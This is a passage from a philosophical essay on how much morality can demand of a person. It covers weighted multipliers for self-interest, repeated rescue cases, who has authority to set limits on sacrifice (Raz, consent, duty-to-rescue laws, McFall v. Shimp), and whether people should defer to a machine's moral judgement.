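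A multiplier of ten is far too low to let Ruth stay at home. Suppose each person she saves gains fifty years of good life, and ten years abroad would be half as good for her as ten years at home. By going, she loses the equivalent of 5 years, and the two hundred people she saves gain 10,000. At *M* = 10 her loss counts as only 50 years, so she must go. She may stay only if *M* is at least 2,000. But with that multiplier, a passer-by would be allowed to let a child with fifty years ahead of him drown if pulling him out would give her a fever that ruined ten days. Very few people would accept that. Hurka reports Helen Frowe's worry that a weight high enough to give plausible results in some cases will be too high in others, and these figures suggest the worry is serious.

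One repair is to let *M* rise with the size of the loss. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the multiplier is five when a person would suffer a headache, and twenty or thirty when she would lose her legs or her life. A formula such as *M* = 5 + *c*, where *c* is the size of her loss, can do the same. A loss of 1 has a multiplier of 6, so she must accept it if others would gain more than 6. A loss of 20 has a multiplier of 25, so she must accept it only if others would gain more than 500. Someone who accepts such a rule can hold that a fever is no excuse for letting a child drown but that the loss of a career might be.

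This does not settle Ruth's case, since a multiplier of thirty is also far below two thousand. Someone who wants to let her stay could make *M* rise much more steeply, or count more things as losses, such as her freedom to choose the main course of her life. They could also hold that some losses are so great that no amount of good makes it a duty to accept them. Hurka's example is being tortured to death, which is a far greater loss than having to run a supply chain.

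*M* may also depend on who would gain. Most people think they have a stronger duty to their own children than to strangers. If that duty is five times as strong and *M* is 10 for strangers, *M* is 2 for their own children. A parent may then put one unit of her own good ahead of two units of her child's, but not ahead of three.

### Why a permission leaves room for choice

Scheffler's proposal permits Ruth to give her own good extra weight but doesn't require her to. If looking after her own good were a second requirement alongside promoting everyone's good, and she had to do whatever had more weight behind it, she would lose nearly all her freedom to choose. Suppose she would again lose 2 by helping, and her own good is weighted ten times, so that her reason to avoid the loss has a strength of 20. She must then refuse to help if others would gain 15, and must help if they would gain 25. She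 has a choice only if they would gain exactly 20.

A permission with a strength of 20 can cancel a duty with a strength of 15, but it cannot create a duty to do the opposite. She may therefore help or not help if others would gain 6, 15 or 18, and she loses the choice only if they would gain more than 20. A machine could work with exact numbers and still leave the decision to her in a wide range of cases.

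Parfit treated both considerations as reasons that can require an act, but he left room for choice in a different way, by denying that the reasons have exact strengths. In some cases neither reason is stronger, yet they aren't equally strong, so a person may act on either. People certainly can't weigh such reasons exactly, but Parfit's view also requires the reasons themselves to be imprecise. Hurka doubts that Ruth's freedom should depend on so obscure a claim, since on Parfit's view she would lose it if her reasons turned out to have exact strengths.

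Having two requirements also makes some generosity wrong. Suppose Ruth can give another person ten units of good or keep nine for herself. If she must follow the stronger reason and her own good has ten times the weight, she must keep the nine. Most people think she may always choose the better outcome, as long as she harms nobody and breaks no promise. If she instead has a permission to favor her own good, she may still give the ten units, because she is free not to use the permission.

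Many people would also let her give up ten units so that somebody else gains nine, even though this makes the outcome slightly worse. The multiplier doesn't cover that case, because it only lets a person count her own good for more. The rule would also have to let her count it for somewhat less.

### Demands that repeat

Unlike Ruth's choice, charity appeals recur. Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* gives two examples. In the first, a person has an envelope on her desk addressed to a famine charity, and utilitarianism requires her to put all her money in it. In the second, she wonders whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that can save a child from a crippling illness. She gives the pound, but if she reasons the same way about every spare pound, she will end up very poor. A multiplier that rises with the size of each loss might protect her from having to give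 all her money at once, but it would not stop her from becoming poor a pound at a time, because each pound is a tiny loss.

Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), also describes a repeated version of the pond case. Hackers will take $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she visits the bank in person. On her way there she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Each rescue takes her about five minutes, and once she enters the bank the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Under Singer's stronger principle, Lisa would have to keep rescuing children until she had lost her house, her car, her books and almost everything else except what she needs to stay healthy. She could never rebuild her life, because she would lose the next day's earnings too.

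Timmerman thinks morality lets Lisa stop rescuing children in time to go to the theatre at least once in the eighty years she has left, which would make the principle false. He agrees that anyone must give up $200 to save one child. But he argues that people who make this judgment about Singer's pond are assuming they will almost never face such a situation.

A defender of Singer could distrust people's reaction to such a strange story, but Timmerman replies that their reaction to the single pond would then be no more trustworthy. This is a good reply to an argument that starts from the pond, though a utilitarian may have other grounds for the principle. Timmerman deliberately doesn't say how many children Lisa must save. He is inclined to think she must save a great many, but fewer than Singer would require.

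A rule with a fixed multiplier may never let a rescuer stop. Suppose she must save a child whenever the child gains more than 10 times what she loses. In this invented example, each rescue takes 1 from her and gives the child 50. She must make the first rescue, because 50 is more than 10, and the thousandth for the same reason. Judging the rescues as a group does not help her, because a hundred of them take 100 from her and do 5,000 of good, which is still more than 10 times her loss.

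The multiplier therefore has to depend on what she has already given up, an approach that Theron Pummer has defended. Let *C* be the total she has given so far, and let *M* = 10 + 2*C*. The rule then gives these results:

| Rescue | Already given (*C*) | Multiplier (*M*) | Benefit to the child | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 10 | 50 | Must rescue |
| 10th | 9 | 28 | 50 | Must rescue |
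| 20th | 19 | 48 | 50 | Must rescue |
| 21st | 20 | 50 | 50 | May stop |

At the twenty-first pond the benefit no longer exceeds *M* times her loss, so she may go home. A cap of 20 on lifetime sacrifice would let her stop at the same point, but it would also let her refuse to spend a dollar to save a child the next day. Under the rising multiplier, she would still have to make a rescue that took only 0.1 from her, because the benefit would exceed fifty times that loss, or 5.

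The multiplier also needs an upper limit. Hurka thinks that however much a person has given, she must still save a life if she would only dirty her clothes. A multiplier that keeps rising will eventually excuse her even from that. But if it stops at 100, say, she must keep making rescues that take 0.1 each, however many there are, because 100 times 0.1 is ten, which is less than fifty. Ten thousand of them would take 1,000 from her, fifty times what she had lost when the rule let her leave the ponds. Perhaps muddy clothes never add up to a serious loss, but then the rule must also specify which small losses add up and which do not.

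Past selfishness might lower the multiplier. Hurka imagines someone who has repeatedly and wrongly refused to help, and who can now give another person a benefit nine times as large as her own loss. Other people would be permitted to decline at that ratio, but perhaps she would not. He thinks this may explain why people who have worked mostly for themselves often want to "give back" when they retire. Again there must be a limit, since even a very selfish person need not die to save two strangers. A machine that applied such a rule would need a record of what each person had given and refused over a lifetime, and some versions of the rule would also require a forecast of what she would give later.

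Douglas Portmore avoids keeping a running total by asking which plans for a whole life are reasonable. A person may volunteer at the food bank today and relax tomorrow, or the other way round, because both plans balance her own good against other people's. This approach works well for ordinary weeks but badly for heroic sacrifices, since a life cut short to save two strangers is not balanced in this way. Portmore accepts that such a sacrifice is irrational, though many people would say it is both rational and admirable.

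Luck affects how much any of these rules would demand of a person. *Differential Demands* argues that even in common-sense morality, a person's duties depend on how many others are helping, what she owns, who is close to her, her psychological makeup and what she knows. Some people face a "sacrifice hazard", where morality suddenly demands a huge sacrifice they could not have foreseen. So nobody can tell from the number alone how demanding a multiplier of 10 is. In a safe and prosperous world, a person might go years without noticing it, while Lisa would lose nearly everything under the same rule.

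### Saving one when two are possible

So far the formula has compared helping with not helping, but people often have several ways to help. Joe Horton described such a case in 2017. Two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can save both by sacrificing her arms, save only one by sacrificing her arms, or do nothing. It seems she may do nothing, because losing both arms is such a great sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because she could save the other without losing anything more.

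Derek Parfit had noticed the pattern decades earlier, in a case where someone can save either one or both of a stranger's arms by making the same great sacrifice. Parfit (1996) thought that saving only one arm might still be heroic but would also be perverse. In *The Ethics of Giving* (2018), Jeff McMahan used the case as an example of when a person may choose not to help at all, but must provide the larger benefit if she does help. Ruth would be in this position if she could save either fifty people or two hundred by spending the same ten years abroad.

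The simple formula misses this because it only compares each way of helping with doing nothing. A rule-writer can fix it by comparing every pair of options. An option is wrong if some alternative would do more good for others, and the extra good is more than *M* times the person's extra loss. If each child's life counts for 50, the bystander's arms count for 12, and *M* = 10, saving both children does 100 of good. That is less than 10 × 12 = 120, so she may do nothing. Saving only one is wrong, because saving both would do 50 more good with no further loss.

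In Horton's puzzle, a bystander dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems to follow that she ought to save neither. A machine that recommended only permissible acts would recommend letting both children die. Horton found this implausible and proposed that her willingness changes what she must do. Since she is prepared to lose her arms for one child, she can't give that loss as a reason for not saving both. She must therefore save both, and if she won't, she ought to save one.

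Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), finds two difficulties in Horton's account. First, it implies that no sacrifice anyone actually makes for others is supererogatory, because anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, and so was not free to refuse. Second, it treats people unequally when they do the same thing. If two bystanders both keep their arms, and only one was ever willing to give them up, Horton would have to say that only the willing one acted wrongly.

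Pummer instead rejects the step from "saving one is wrong" to "save neither". He imagines a person who can press one button to save a hundred children, or another to save the same hundred and also keep one more child from losing a foot. Either button will drop her into a pit of red-hot coals. Pummer thinks she may refuse to press either, but that pressing the first is wrong because she could have saved the foot as well. Yet it would be absurd to tell her that unless she saves the foot, she must let the hundred children die. Pummer says that if she is not going to do the best thing, she has a *conditional permission* to do the next best thing or nothing, even though saving only the hundred is still wrong.

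A machine could follow Pummer by removing the option the person refuses to take and running the comparison again. Without the option of saving both children, Horton's bystander can do only 50 units of good, which is less than 120, so she may save one child or neither. If the rescue took nothing from her, she would have to save that child. The machine should still tell her that saving only one is wrong when she could save both.

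In the case of the coals, whether she has to press a button also depends heavily on the multiplier. At *M* = 10 she would have to, unless dying in the coals were more than ten times as bad for her as an ordinary death.

### Choosing the number

A programmer could write all this as a rule. The rule would need a starting value for *M*, a rate at which *M* rises with the size of a loss, another rate for past giving, and a ceiling. Philosophers choose such values by checking what the rule implies about particular cases, but a wide range of values fits the cases on which most people agree.

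Common judgments leave a wide range of possible values for a single fixed multiplier, *M*, if each life again counts as fifty good years. Most people think a person may decline to die for two strangers, so *M* must be at least 2. They also think the passer-by must ruin her clothes to save the child. If that is as bad for her as losing one good day, *M* must be below 18,250. Every number in that range fits both judgments, including Scheffler's ten, which would require Ruth to go abroad, and two thousand, which would let her stay. The ends of the range are also open to dispute, since a consequentialist thinks *M* is 1 and someone who denies any duty to aid thinks no number is high enough.

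Narrowing the range takes judgments about cases like Ruth's, and people disagree about those cases. Training a machine on thousands of human verdicts would not avoid the problem, because the machine would learn roughly the multiplier those people favoured. Verdicts from a different group could have led it to a different one, so whoever picked the group would have a large part in setting Ruth's limit.

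## Who has the authority to say how much a person must give up?

If a machine learned Ruth's limit from other people's verdicts, somebody would first have to choose those people. How to choose them depends on whether the limit already exists. If it does, their verdicts are attempts to find it, and the best people to ask are the most accurate judges. If morality leaves the limit open, there is no answer yet for them to get right. Their verdicts then help settle the limit, so they need some right to decide.

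A surveyor finds a boundary by reading the old deeds and marking the line they describe, so she can get it wrong by misreading them. Two neighbours who have no deeds settle a boundary by agreeing to build a fence along a row of trees. They may pick an inconvenient line, but they can't be mistaken about where the boundary was, because there wasn't one until they agreed on it.

Setting limits on sacrifice may require both reasoning and choice. Common judgments were consistent with a very wide range of multipliers. We might find the right number in that range with a better argument, or there may be no right number, in which case a society that needs one has to choose it. Thomas Aquinas thought much of the law was chosen in this way. In his view, morality requires a society to punish criminals, but lawmakers must choose the sentences.

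### What would make someone fit to decide?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. "Ruth may stay" could then be true even if everyone she knows condemned her for staying. The best judge is whoever is most likely to be right, presumably someone careful and well informed who has nothing to gain. But realism doesn't imply that this person should decide for Ruth, because one of the moral facts may be that she is entitled to make this choice herself, even badly. The facts may also be imprecise, in which case even a perfect judge could give only a range, and somebody would still have to choose within it.

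Constructivists hold that moral principles are correct because people would accept them under suitable conditions. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To test a principle, one asks what each person would have to put up with under it and under the alternatives, then compares individual people's objections in pairs. The child in the pond could object to a principle that let the passer-by leave him there, because he would die. The passer-by could object to a principle requiring her to save him, because she would ruin her clothes. He can therefore reasonably reject the first principle, but she cannot reasonably reject the second.

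Ruth's case is harder. She can object to a principle that might call on anyone, at any time, to give up ten years, but a person who will die of malaria can object to a principle that lets Ruth stay. Scanlon does not let the complaints of different people add up, so the number who will die, two hundred, matters less than one might expect. He thought people must prevent very bad things when they can do so at slight or even moderate sacrifice, but he did not say how much is moderate. Thomas Nagel doubted that the test always has an answer. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), he argued that in a very unequal world the poor could reasonably refuse a system that improved their lives only slowly, while the rich could reasonably refuse one that transformed theirs overnight.

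Where Scanlon's test works, anyone who can see the case from each side is fit to judge. A vote is weak evidence of whether a principle passes the test, because voters can reject a principle unreasonably.

For a relativist, the answer depends on the society. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, distinguished two kinds of relativism in his Tanner Lectures. Under *local* relativism, some values hold everywhere, but social practices determine how they apply. For instance, helping the needy might be a duty in every society, while custom sets the share at a tenth of income in one and at whatever a guest asks for in another. Under *radical* relativism, every standard of value depends on a social condition, such as people practising it. The best judge of Ruth's duty would then be someone who knows her community's practices well, much as a native speaker is the best judge of grammar.

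Under radical relativism, Singer would have been wrong about what his readers owed simply because hardly anyone in Britain in 1971 gave away a large part of their income. It also doesn't settle which community counts for Ruth, who belongs to a law firm, a choir and a country, and may move abroad. Local relativism avoids the first problem, because a critic can still argue that a custom is a poor way of helping the needy.

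### The person who pays and the people who would live

Ruth has a good claim to decide whether she goes. She will have the fevers and miss the choir, and she knows better than anyone what the choir means to her. And if somebody else decided, her going would no longer be a gift.

The obvious objection to letting people decide for themselves is that they are biased in their own favour, which John Locke gave as a reason for having governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Catherine Wilson's sharper version, that well-off people who defend being allowed to keep what they have may just be protecting their privileges. People can also be biased against themselves. A dutiful daughter may think she must give up her career for a father who would manage well with a paid carer.

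These worries have more force against a person's authority to decide what would be wrong than against her authority to decide what she will do. Ruth may be entitled to decide whether she goes, even if she isn't entitled to decide whether staying would be wrong. The passer-by can choose whether to help the child, but she can't make it permissible to leave the child by announcing that her limit is getting her clothes dirty.

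The people who would be saved also have a claim to this authority, because they stand to lose most. If Ruth owes them help, they are also the ones she would wrong by refusing. A person who is owed something can generally insist on it, complain if it doesn't arrive, or let the other person off, as a creditor can forgive a debt.

But Sally is no more impartial about Joe's kidney than Joe is. If she set the limit, she would have little reason to stop before it covered whatever she needed. Giving everyone affected a vote would not help, since Ruth would lose by two hundred to one. The beneficiaries can lower what Ruth owes them by forgiving the debt, but they can't raise it by asking for more. In her case nobody can consult them, because nobody will ever know which two hundred people the better supply chain saved.

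### Consent to a sacrifice

When Joe agrees to give Sally a kidney, the surgeon may do something that would otherwise be a serious assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the ability to change people's rights and duties in this way a *normative power*. Consent can also give some of that power to someone else. If Ruth signs the charity's contract, her manager gains the power to give her a duty to work in one town rather than another. York's village guard accepted a much greater burden in the same way.

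Locke held that people cannot consent to give a government the power to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish them. A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, objecting is easy, and the consequences of objecting are not too severe. These conditions are rarely met when relatives wait in silence for a brother to offer his kidney. Transplant teams therefore interview possible donors alone, and some will tell the family only that a reluctant relative is unsuitable.

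David Hume made a similar point against the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared such a person to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Yet a bad alternative does not always cancel consent. People who buy health insurance because they fear illness are bound by what they agreed to, and so are soldiers who agree to a ceasefire because they fear death.

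It also matters when a person withdraws. Before a bone-marrow transplant, doctors destroy the patient's own marrow with drugs or radiation. A donor who changes his mind the week before this treatment has declined to help, but one who changes his mind afterward has probably killed the patient. The second donor seems to have a much stronger duty to donate because he led others to rely on him, though few people would want doctors to take his marrow by force.

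If every sacrifice needed consent, any citizen could escape taxes by refusing, including someone who just wanted others to pay for the roads. Raz thought theories that base all authority on consent give too much respect to such refusals.

### The community and the expert

A community can set the limit by law instead of leaving each person to judge. This helps because people disagree about what they owe, and some shared problems get worse while they argue. A law gives everyone the same rule in advance and can divide the burden fairly. It also binds the people who voted for it, which should make them careful about what they ask of others.

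That last safeguard fails when a majority votes for sacrifices that a minority will make. During the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the United States drafted men who were too young to vote in most states, so older voters chose the representatives who decided that these men should risk their lives. The same danger arises when healthy people vote on what the sick will go without, or when people who never walk vote on how a driverless car should treat pedestrians.

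An expert might avoid both kinds of bias. Much of Ruth's question is factual, and someone who has run malaria programmes can tell her whether going would save two hundred lives or five. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on authority distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgement gives others a reason to *believe* something, from practical authorities, whose directives give others a reason to *act*. A doctor who diagnoses malaria has theoretical authority, but being right about the disease doesn't give her practical authority over Ruth's career.

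Moral philosophers have thought about the remaining part of the question longer than most people, and could be called experts on it. But Kagan and Kamm, who have both spent decades on the subject, disagree about whether there is any limit to what a person must give up, so a person who wanted to follow the experts would have to decide for herself which ones to follow. She would face the same difficulty with an artificial moral adviser.

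### Raz's test

Raz's account of authority explains when someone should follow an expert or a government instead of her own judgement. He called it the *service conception*, because on this view an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

1. A person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she followed the authority's directives than if she did not. Raz called this the *normal justification thesis*.
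2. On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This is the *independence condition*.
3. The directives come from the authority's own attempt to weigh those same reasons. This is the *dependence thesis*.

When all three hold, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons. Suppose a mountain guide tells a climber to turn back. If the climber weighs the order against her own opinion of the weather and carries on because her opinion seems stronger, she gains nothing from having a guide. The anarchist Robert Paul Wolff argued that a rational person must always act on her own view of right and wrong. Raz thought his account answered Wolff, because a climber can use her own judgement to recognise that the guide's is better.

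The independence condition protects what Raz called autonomy. In his view, people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their projects, commitments and relationships, so making their own choice can be worthwhile even if someone else would choose better. In *The Problem of Authority*, a 2006 article that revised and defended the account, Raz added that people must be able to *know* that an authority is legitimate. An adviser with a perfect but secret record would have no authority over Ruth, because she could not reliably tell him from a fraud.

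Kirby argues that Raz's wider work is inconsistent on this point. If subjects must reliably believe that an authority meets the conditions, they keep the final judgement about whom to obey. But Raz also thought a government could rightly act on true views about the good that some citizens reject, and those citizens would not believe that it meets the conditions. Requiring the belief seems safer for a decision about sacrifice, because otherwise anyone who was right about Ruth's duty could claim authority over her, even if she had no way of checking.

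Raz's test gives the charity's experts very little authority over Ruth's choice of career. Their estimates are better than hers, but the choice of how to spend ten years of work is a clear example of what the independence condition protects. Most people think she may either stay or go. If they are right, she acts acceptably on her reasons either way, so the experts also lack authority because a directive to go could not improve on that.

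The dispute about Ruth's limit remains even with this test. Kirby notes that for Raz the value of autonomy is one reason among others and can be outweighed. To apply the independence condition, someone has to judge whether it matters more that Ruth decides for herself or that two hundred people live, if she is likely to decide wrongly. Singer and Kamm would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about whether she may stay.

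A transplant team knows far more than Joe about what losing a kidney would do to him. If a panel of doctors and philosophers had an excellent record of identifying people who ought to donate, it might well satisfy the normal justification thesis. Most people would still deny it any authority over Joe's body. Raz could say that control of one's body matters even more to autonomy than choice of career does. That seems true but may not fully explain the objection, since taking Joe's kidney by force would be wrong even if he were too confused to choose. The right to impose a duty also differs from the right to enforce it, so a panel that could tell Joe he must donate would need further justification before a surgeon could remove his kidney against his will.

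A tax passes the test more easily. Few people's lives would be much better if they picked their own tax rate, and no taxpayer can work out alone what the hospitals need or make others pay their share. Raz's account still has a gap. Suppose a woman sends the money she owes in tax to Oxfam, where it does more good. She isn't freeloading in the ordinary way, and she might act less well on her reasons if she followed the tax law. A defender of the state can answer that what she owns, and so what she can give away, depends partly on fair tax rules. But if her judgement about the money is better, Raz's test seems to leave her with only a reason to keep a useful system going.

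### A cousin's bone marrow

In 1978, Robert McFall of Pittsburgh had a rare and usually fatal bone-marrow disease. Tests showed that his cousin, David Shimp, was the only suitable donor, but Shimp refused to continue. Healthy donors generally regrow their marrow. According to Quimbee's *McFall v. Shimp*, a summary for law students, Shimp worried about the anaesthetic and lasting pain, and that chemicals at work might have damaged his body's ability to regrow marrow. McFall asked a court to order further tests and, eventually, the transplant. His lawyers relied on an English statute almost seven hundred years old.

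In *McFall v. Shimp*, the Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas refused on 26 July to order Shimp to donate bone marrow. The judge explained that nobody has a duty under the common law to rescue another person. He admitted that this rule looks revolting, but thought a free society depended on it because such a society exists to protect individuals, not to use them. He said that, morally, the decision rested with Shimp, and in the same sentence called his refusal "morally indefensible". These two claims are consistent, because Shimp could have the authority to decide and still decide wrongly.

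The judge gave two main reasons for not compelling Shimp. The first was that such a rule would have no limits, and nobody could imagine where to draw the line. This reason is weaker, because a legislature could limit the rule to tissue that grows back, or to cases where one donor is the patient's only hope. The second was that someone would have had to hold Shimp down and put a needle in his bone, which the judge compared to a society sinking its teeth into a person's neck. That objection does not depend on how much marrow the doctors take or how quickly it grows back.

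The judge left open whether McFall could sue for damages. Awarding them would have treated Shimp's refusal as a wrong without forcing a medical procedure on him. McFall died before he could sue. The Michigan Daily's *Anemia victim McFall dies of hemorrhage* (1978) reported that he died on 10 August of a haemorrhage, which a hospital spokeswoman said might have happened even with a transplant.

### Aid that the law can reasonably expect

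Many European countries punish people for failing to rescue. Section 323c of Germany's criminal code requires people to help in accidents, common dangers and emergencies when help is necessary and "can reasonably be expected under the circumstances", in particular when they can help without substantial danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. The passer-by at the pond would break this law by walking on, but Ruth would not by staying at her firm, since chronic malaria in another country is not an emergency of this kind and no court would consider it reasonable to expect her to spend ten years abroad.

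The statute sets no number for how much a person must give up. It leaves a judge to decide what is reasonable in each case. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports that a local court fined people between 2,400 and 3,600 euros for walking past an old man who lay collapsed in a bank.

Neighbouring countries use similar tests. The *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* also requires people to help only when this could reasonably be expected of them, but allows up to three years in prison for failing to do so. Austria's law, published by JUSLINE as *§ 95 StGB Unterlassung der Hilfeleistung*, is more specific and excuses anyone who could help only by risking life or limb or by harming other weighty interests. In the United States, the common-law rule has exceptions, such as a Vermont statute that fines people up to $100 for failing to give reasonable help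 to someone in grave danger.

An earlier version of the German law shows how a vague standard can go wrong. In 1935, the Nazi government made it a crime to withhold help that was a duty according to "healthy popular feeling". That wording let judges punish people based on what they thought the nation felt. An East German edition of the code, the *Strafgesetzbuch* (1954), keeps the duty to help but notes that the phrase was removed because it was Nazi. West Germany replaced it with the present test of what is "reasonable". That word is also vague, but it directs the judge to the rescuer's danger and other duties, which the rescuer can argue about in court.

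Section 323c might have changed the moral message in McFall's case, but it is unlikely to have changed the outcome, because it allows a penalty after someone has refused but doesn't allow anyone to take marrow by force.

### Taxes and soldiers

States do compel some large sacrifices. They take a substantial part of most people's income, and many have conscripted men to fight. In 1918, the US Supreme Court upheld the draft and rejected the claim that it was a form of involuntary servitude. Five years after the US stopped drafting men, a Pennsylvania judge found it unthinkable to force a man to donate bone marrow.

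Part of the explanation is that taxes and drafts follow general rules that a legislature passes in advance, whereas McFall asked a court to single out his cousin. But a legislature could also register marrow donors and call them up by lottery, and many people who accept conscription would reject that. Another explanation is that a conscript benefits from defending the country he lives in, although one who dies benefits very little. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a risk to somebody's whole body than a guaranteed intrusion into part of it. If so, the law's treatment of soldiers and donors may not rest on one consistent principle.

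Conscription laws contain something like Raz's independence condition. Under Germany's constitution, nobody may be forced to fight with weapons against his conscience, and many other countries let objectors do civilian service instead. The state accepts that letting objectors decide for themselves whether to kill matters more than following the army's judgement of what the country needs.

Robert Nozick thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, because taking five hours of somebody's earnings is like making her work five hours for another person's benefit. The comparison leaves out how much a taxpayer can still choose. Ruth can change jobs, work less or start another choir, and her tax will depend on what she earns, but if the state sent her to run the supply chain, it would decide how she spent her days.

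### Leaving the impartial part to institutions

Nagel used this difference to propose a moral division of labour between individuals and institutions. People see the world from a personal point of view, in which their own lives matter most, and from an impartial one, in which everyone's life matters equally. Nagel thought institutions should do most of what the impartial view requires, because individuals could not satisfy both views by trying harder in each decision. If taxes pay for hospitals, schools and aid, people can spend their remaining money and time on their own lives without living well at the expense of those who have less.

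In such a world, well-funded public health programmes would already supply the nets and drugs, so Ruth would save far fewer people by going abroad. She could justify staying without a very high multiplier. She would also pay her share along with everybody else, and would not have to decide every month whether to give up more.

In a 1975 review of Nozick's book, Nagel went further. People often think that someone ought to help but that nobody may force him to, as the judge thought of Shimp. Nagel thought the reverse was sometimes true. In his view, a state may make people support the poor through automatic taxes, even though it would be unreasonable to insist that they give as much voluntarily. Repeatedly deciding to part with one's own money is hard, and a tax removes the need to decide.

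This is plausible as long as the taxes exist and work. But no government taxes the world's rich on behalf of the world's poor, and most national governments spend only a small part of their budgets abroad. The two hundred people in Ruth's case are at risk because institutions have failed to protect them. If that failure leaves her free to ignore them, well-off people can reduce what they owe by voting against the institutions that would collect it. Ruth's own work might weaken those institutions, if her clients pay her to keep their money from the tax authorities.

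One response is that people in this position must work to create better institutions. Liam Murphy objected in 1998 that this can't be their only duty. If a fair tax system is meant to relieve suffering, and a rich person could relieve more by giving money directly than by campaigning for a reform that will probably fail, it would be strange to tell her to campaign. His own fair-share rule would at least give her a definite amount to pay, though some people would still go without help.

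## Should a person accept a machine's moral judgement over their own?

Murphy's rule gives a well-off person a definite amount to pay, but only if she believes the rule. Suppose she asks a machine instead, and it answers that she ought to give away a third of her income, while she thinks a tenth is enough. If she has good evidence that the machine is usually right about such questions, should she change her mind?

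This question is about what to believe, whereas Raz's test is about whose directives to follow. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Hardly anyone minds relying on a phone to get around New York, but many people, including Howell, think there is something wrong with asking a phone whether to eat a steak and believing whatever it answers. They think so even assuming that there are objective moral truths and that some people know them.

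Moral deference means accepting a moral judgement because someone else made it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. If a friend points out a reason Ruth had missed, and that reason convinces her, she isn't deferring. Howell thinks some kinds of deference are more troubling than others. Few would object if a malaria expert told Ruth how many people she would save by going abroad, and she concluded from this that she ought to go. She might also ask a priest who shares her values what to do when two of them conflict, using him as a sort of "moral calculator". Or she might adopt a value she had never held because the priest tells her to, which Howell finds the most troubling.

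### Why moral deference seems odd

Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that the oddness of deferring to others on moral questions is a puzzle for moral realists. People readily defer to experts about geography and physics. If there are also moral facts that are hard to discover, some people are presumably better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger.

One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. They have no agreed qualifications, they contradict each other, and a person would seem to need moral knowledge already to check their record. Howell replies that a person could test a judge on questions she understands and then trust him on others. He adds that most people trust scientists whose records they could never check. His best example is a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie and that abortion was wrong.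 He should believe the name again, but it seems odd to believe again that abortion is wrong just because he once did. Yet he has no more reason to distrust his former self about abortion than about his wife's name.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion differently, by comparing moral deference to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. If that were the full explanation, people should stop being suspicious once a machine is clearly the better judge. But Google Morals seems objectionable even if its answers are excellent, so this is probably not the full explanation.

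*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) argues that a person who simply accepts another's moral judgement lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and identify the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. These abilities take practice, and nobody acquires them just by hearing the right answer. A woman who gives away a tenth of her income only because a machine told her to may not know whether a tenth is still right after her salary doubles or her brother loses his job.

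Hills also thinks deference affects how much credit an act deserves. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, perhaps with good motives. But he isn't responding to what makes it right, so his act lacks moral worth.

Howell thinks the problem with deferring lies in the person's character. If she believes on trust that she should help the needy, she may feel no wish to help them, and the belief may be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills answers that the same can happen to someone who reaches the belief by intuition, and that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards better judgement. That seems right, and it suggests that deferring once is less dangerous than never learning to judge for oneself.

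### When deferring is the better choice

Several philosophers think the case against deference rests on unusual examples. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake, can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit, and phones a friend for advice. Sliwa argues that what is badly wrong with Sam is his ignorance, because anyone should know that a child's life matters more than a suit. Since Sam doesn't know this, he is right to ask, and he would probably do worse on his own.

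Taking ordinary moral advice is less strange. Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more towards their wedding than Sara's. Because they would save money if it were fair, they have reason to distrust their own opinion, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. Someone deciding how much of her income to give away has the same problem. Sliwa adds that thinking harder may not help, because the person may just think of better excuses.

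David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so morality sometimes requires them to defer to a better judge. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, agrees that refusing to defer can be "unjustified recklessness". The risk often falls on people other than the one deciding. If a donor trusts her own judgement and wrongly concludes that she owes nothing, others may die.

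But Enoch's principle could lead to extreme results when the question is how much to sacrifice. Ruth may be doing wrong if she stays, while hardly anyone apart from an egoist will think she has acted wrongly if she goes. Someone who cared only about avoiding wrongdoing would therefore nearly always make the larger sacrifice, even if she thought it very unlikely that morality required it. The principle avoids this result because it applies only when other things are equal, and going would take ten years of Ruth's life. So she needs a view about how much her own loss matters before she can tell whether the principle applies to her.

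Hills accepts that some people should defer. A temperate person can stop after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he will finish the bottle shouldn't copy her. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow someone else's. Hills and Sliwa therefore disagree less about whether such people should defer than about whether they lose anything by deferring.

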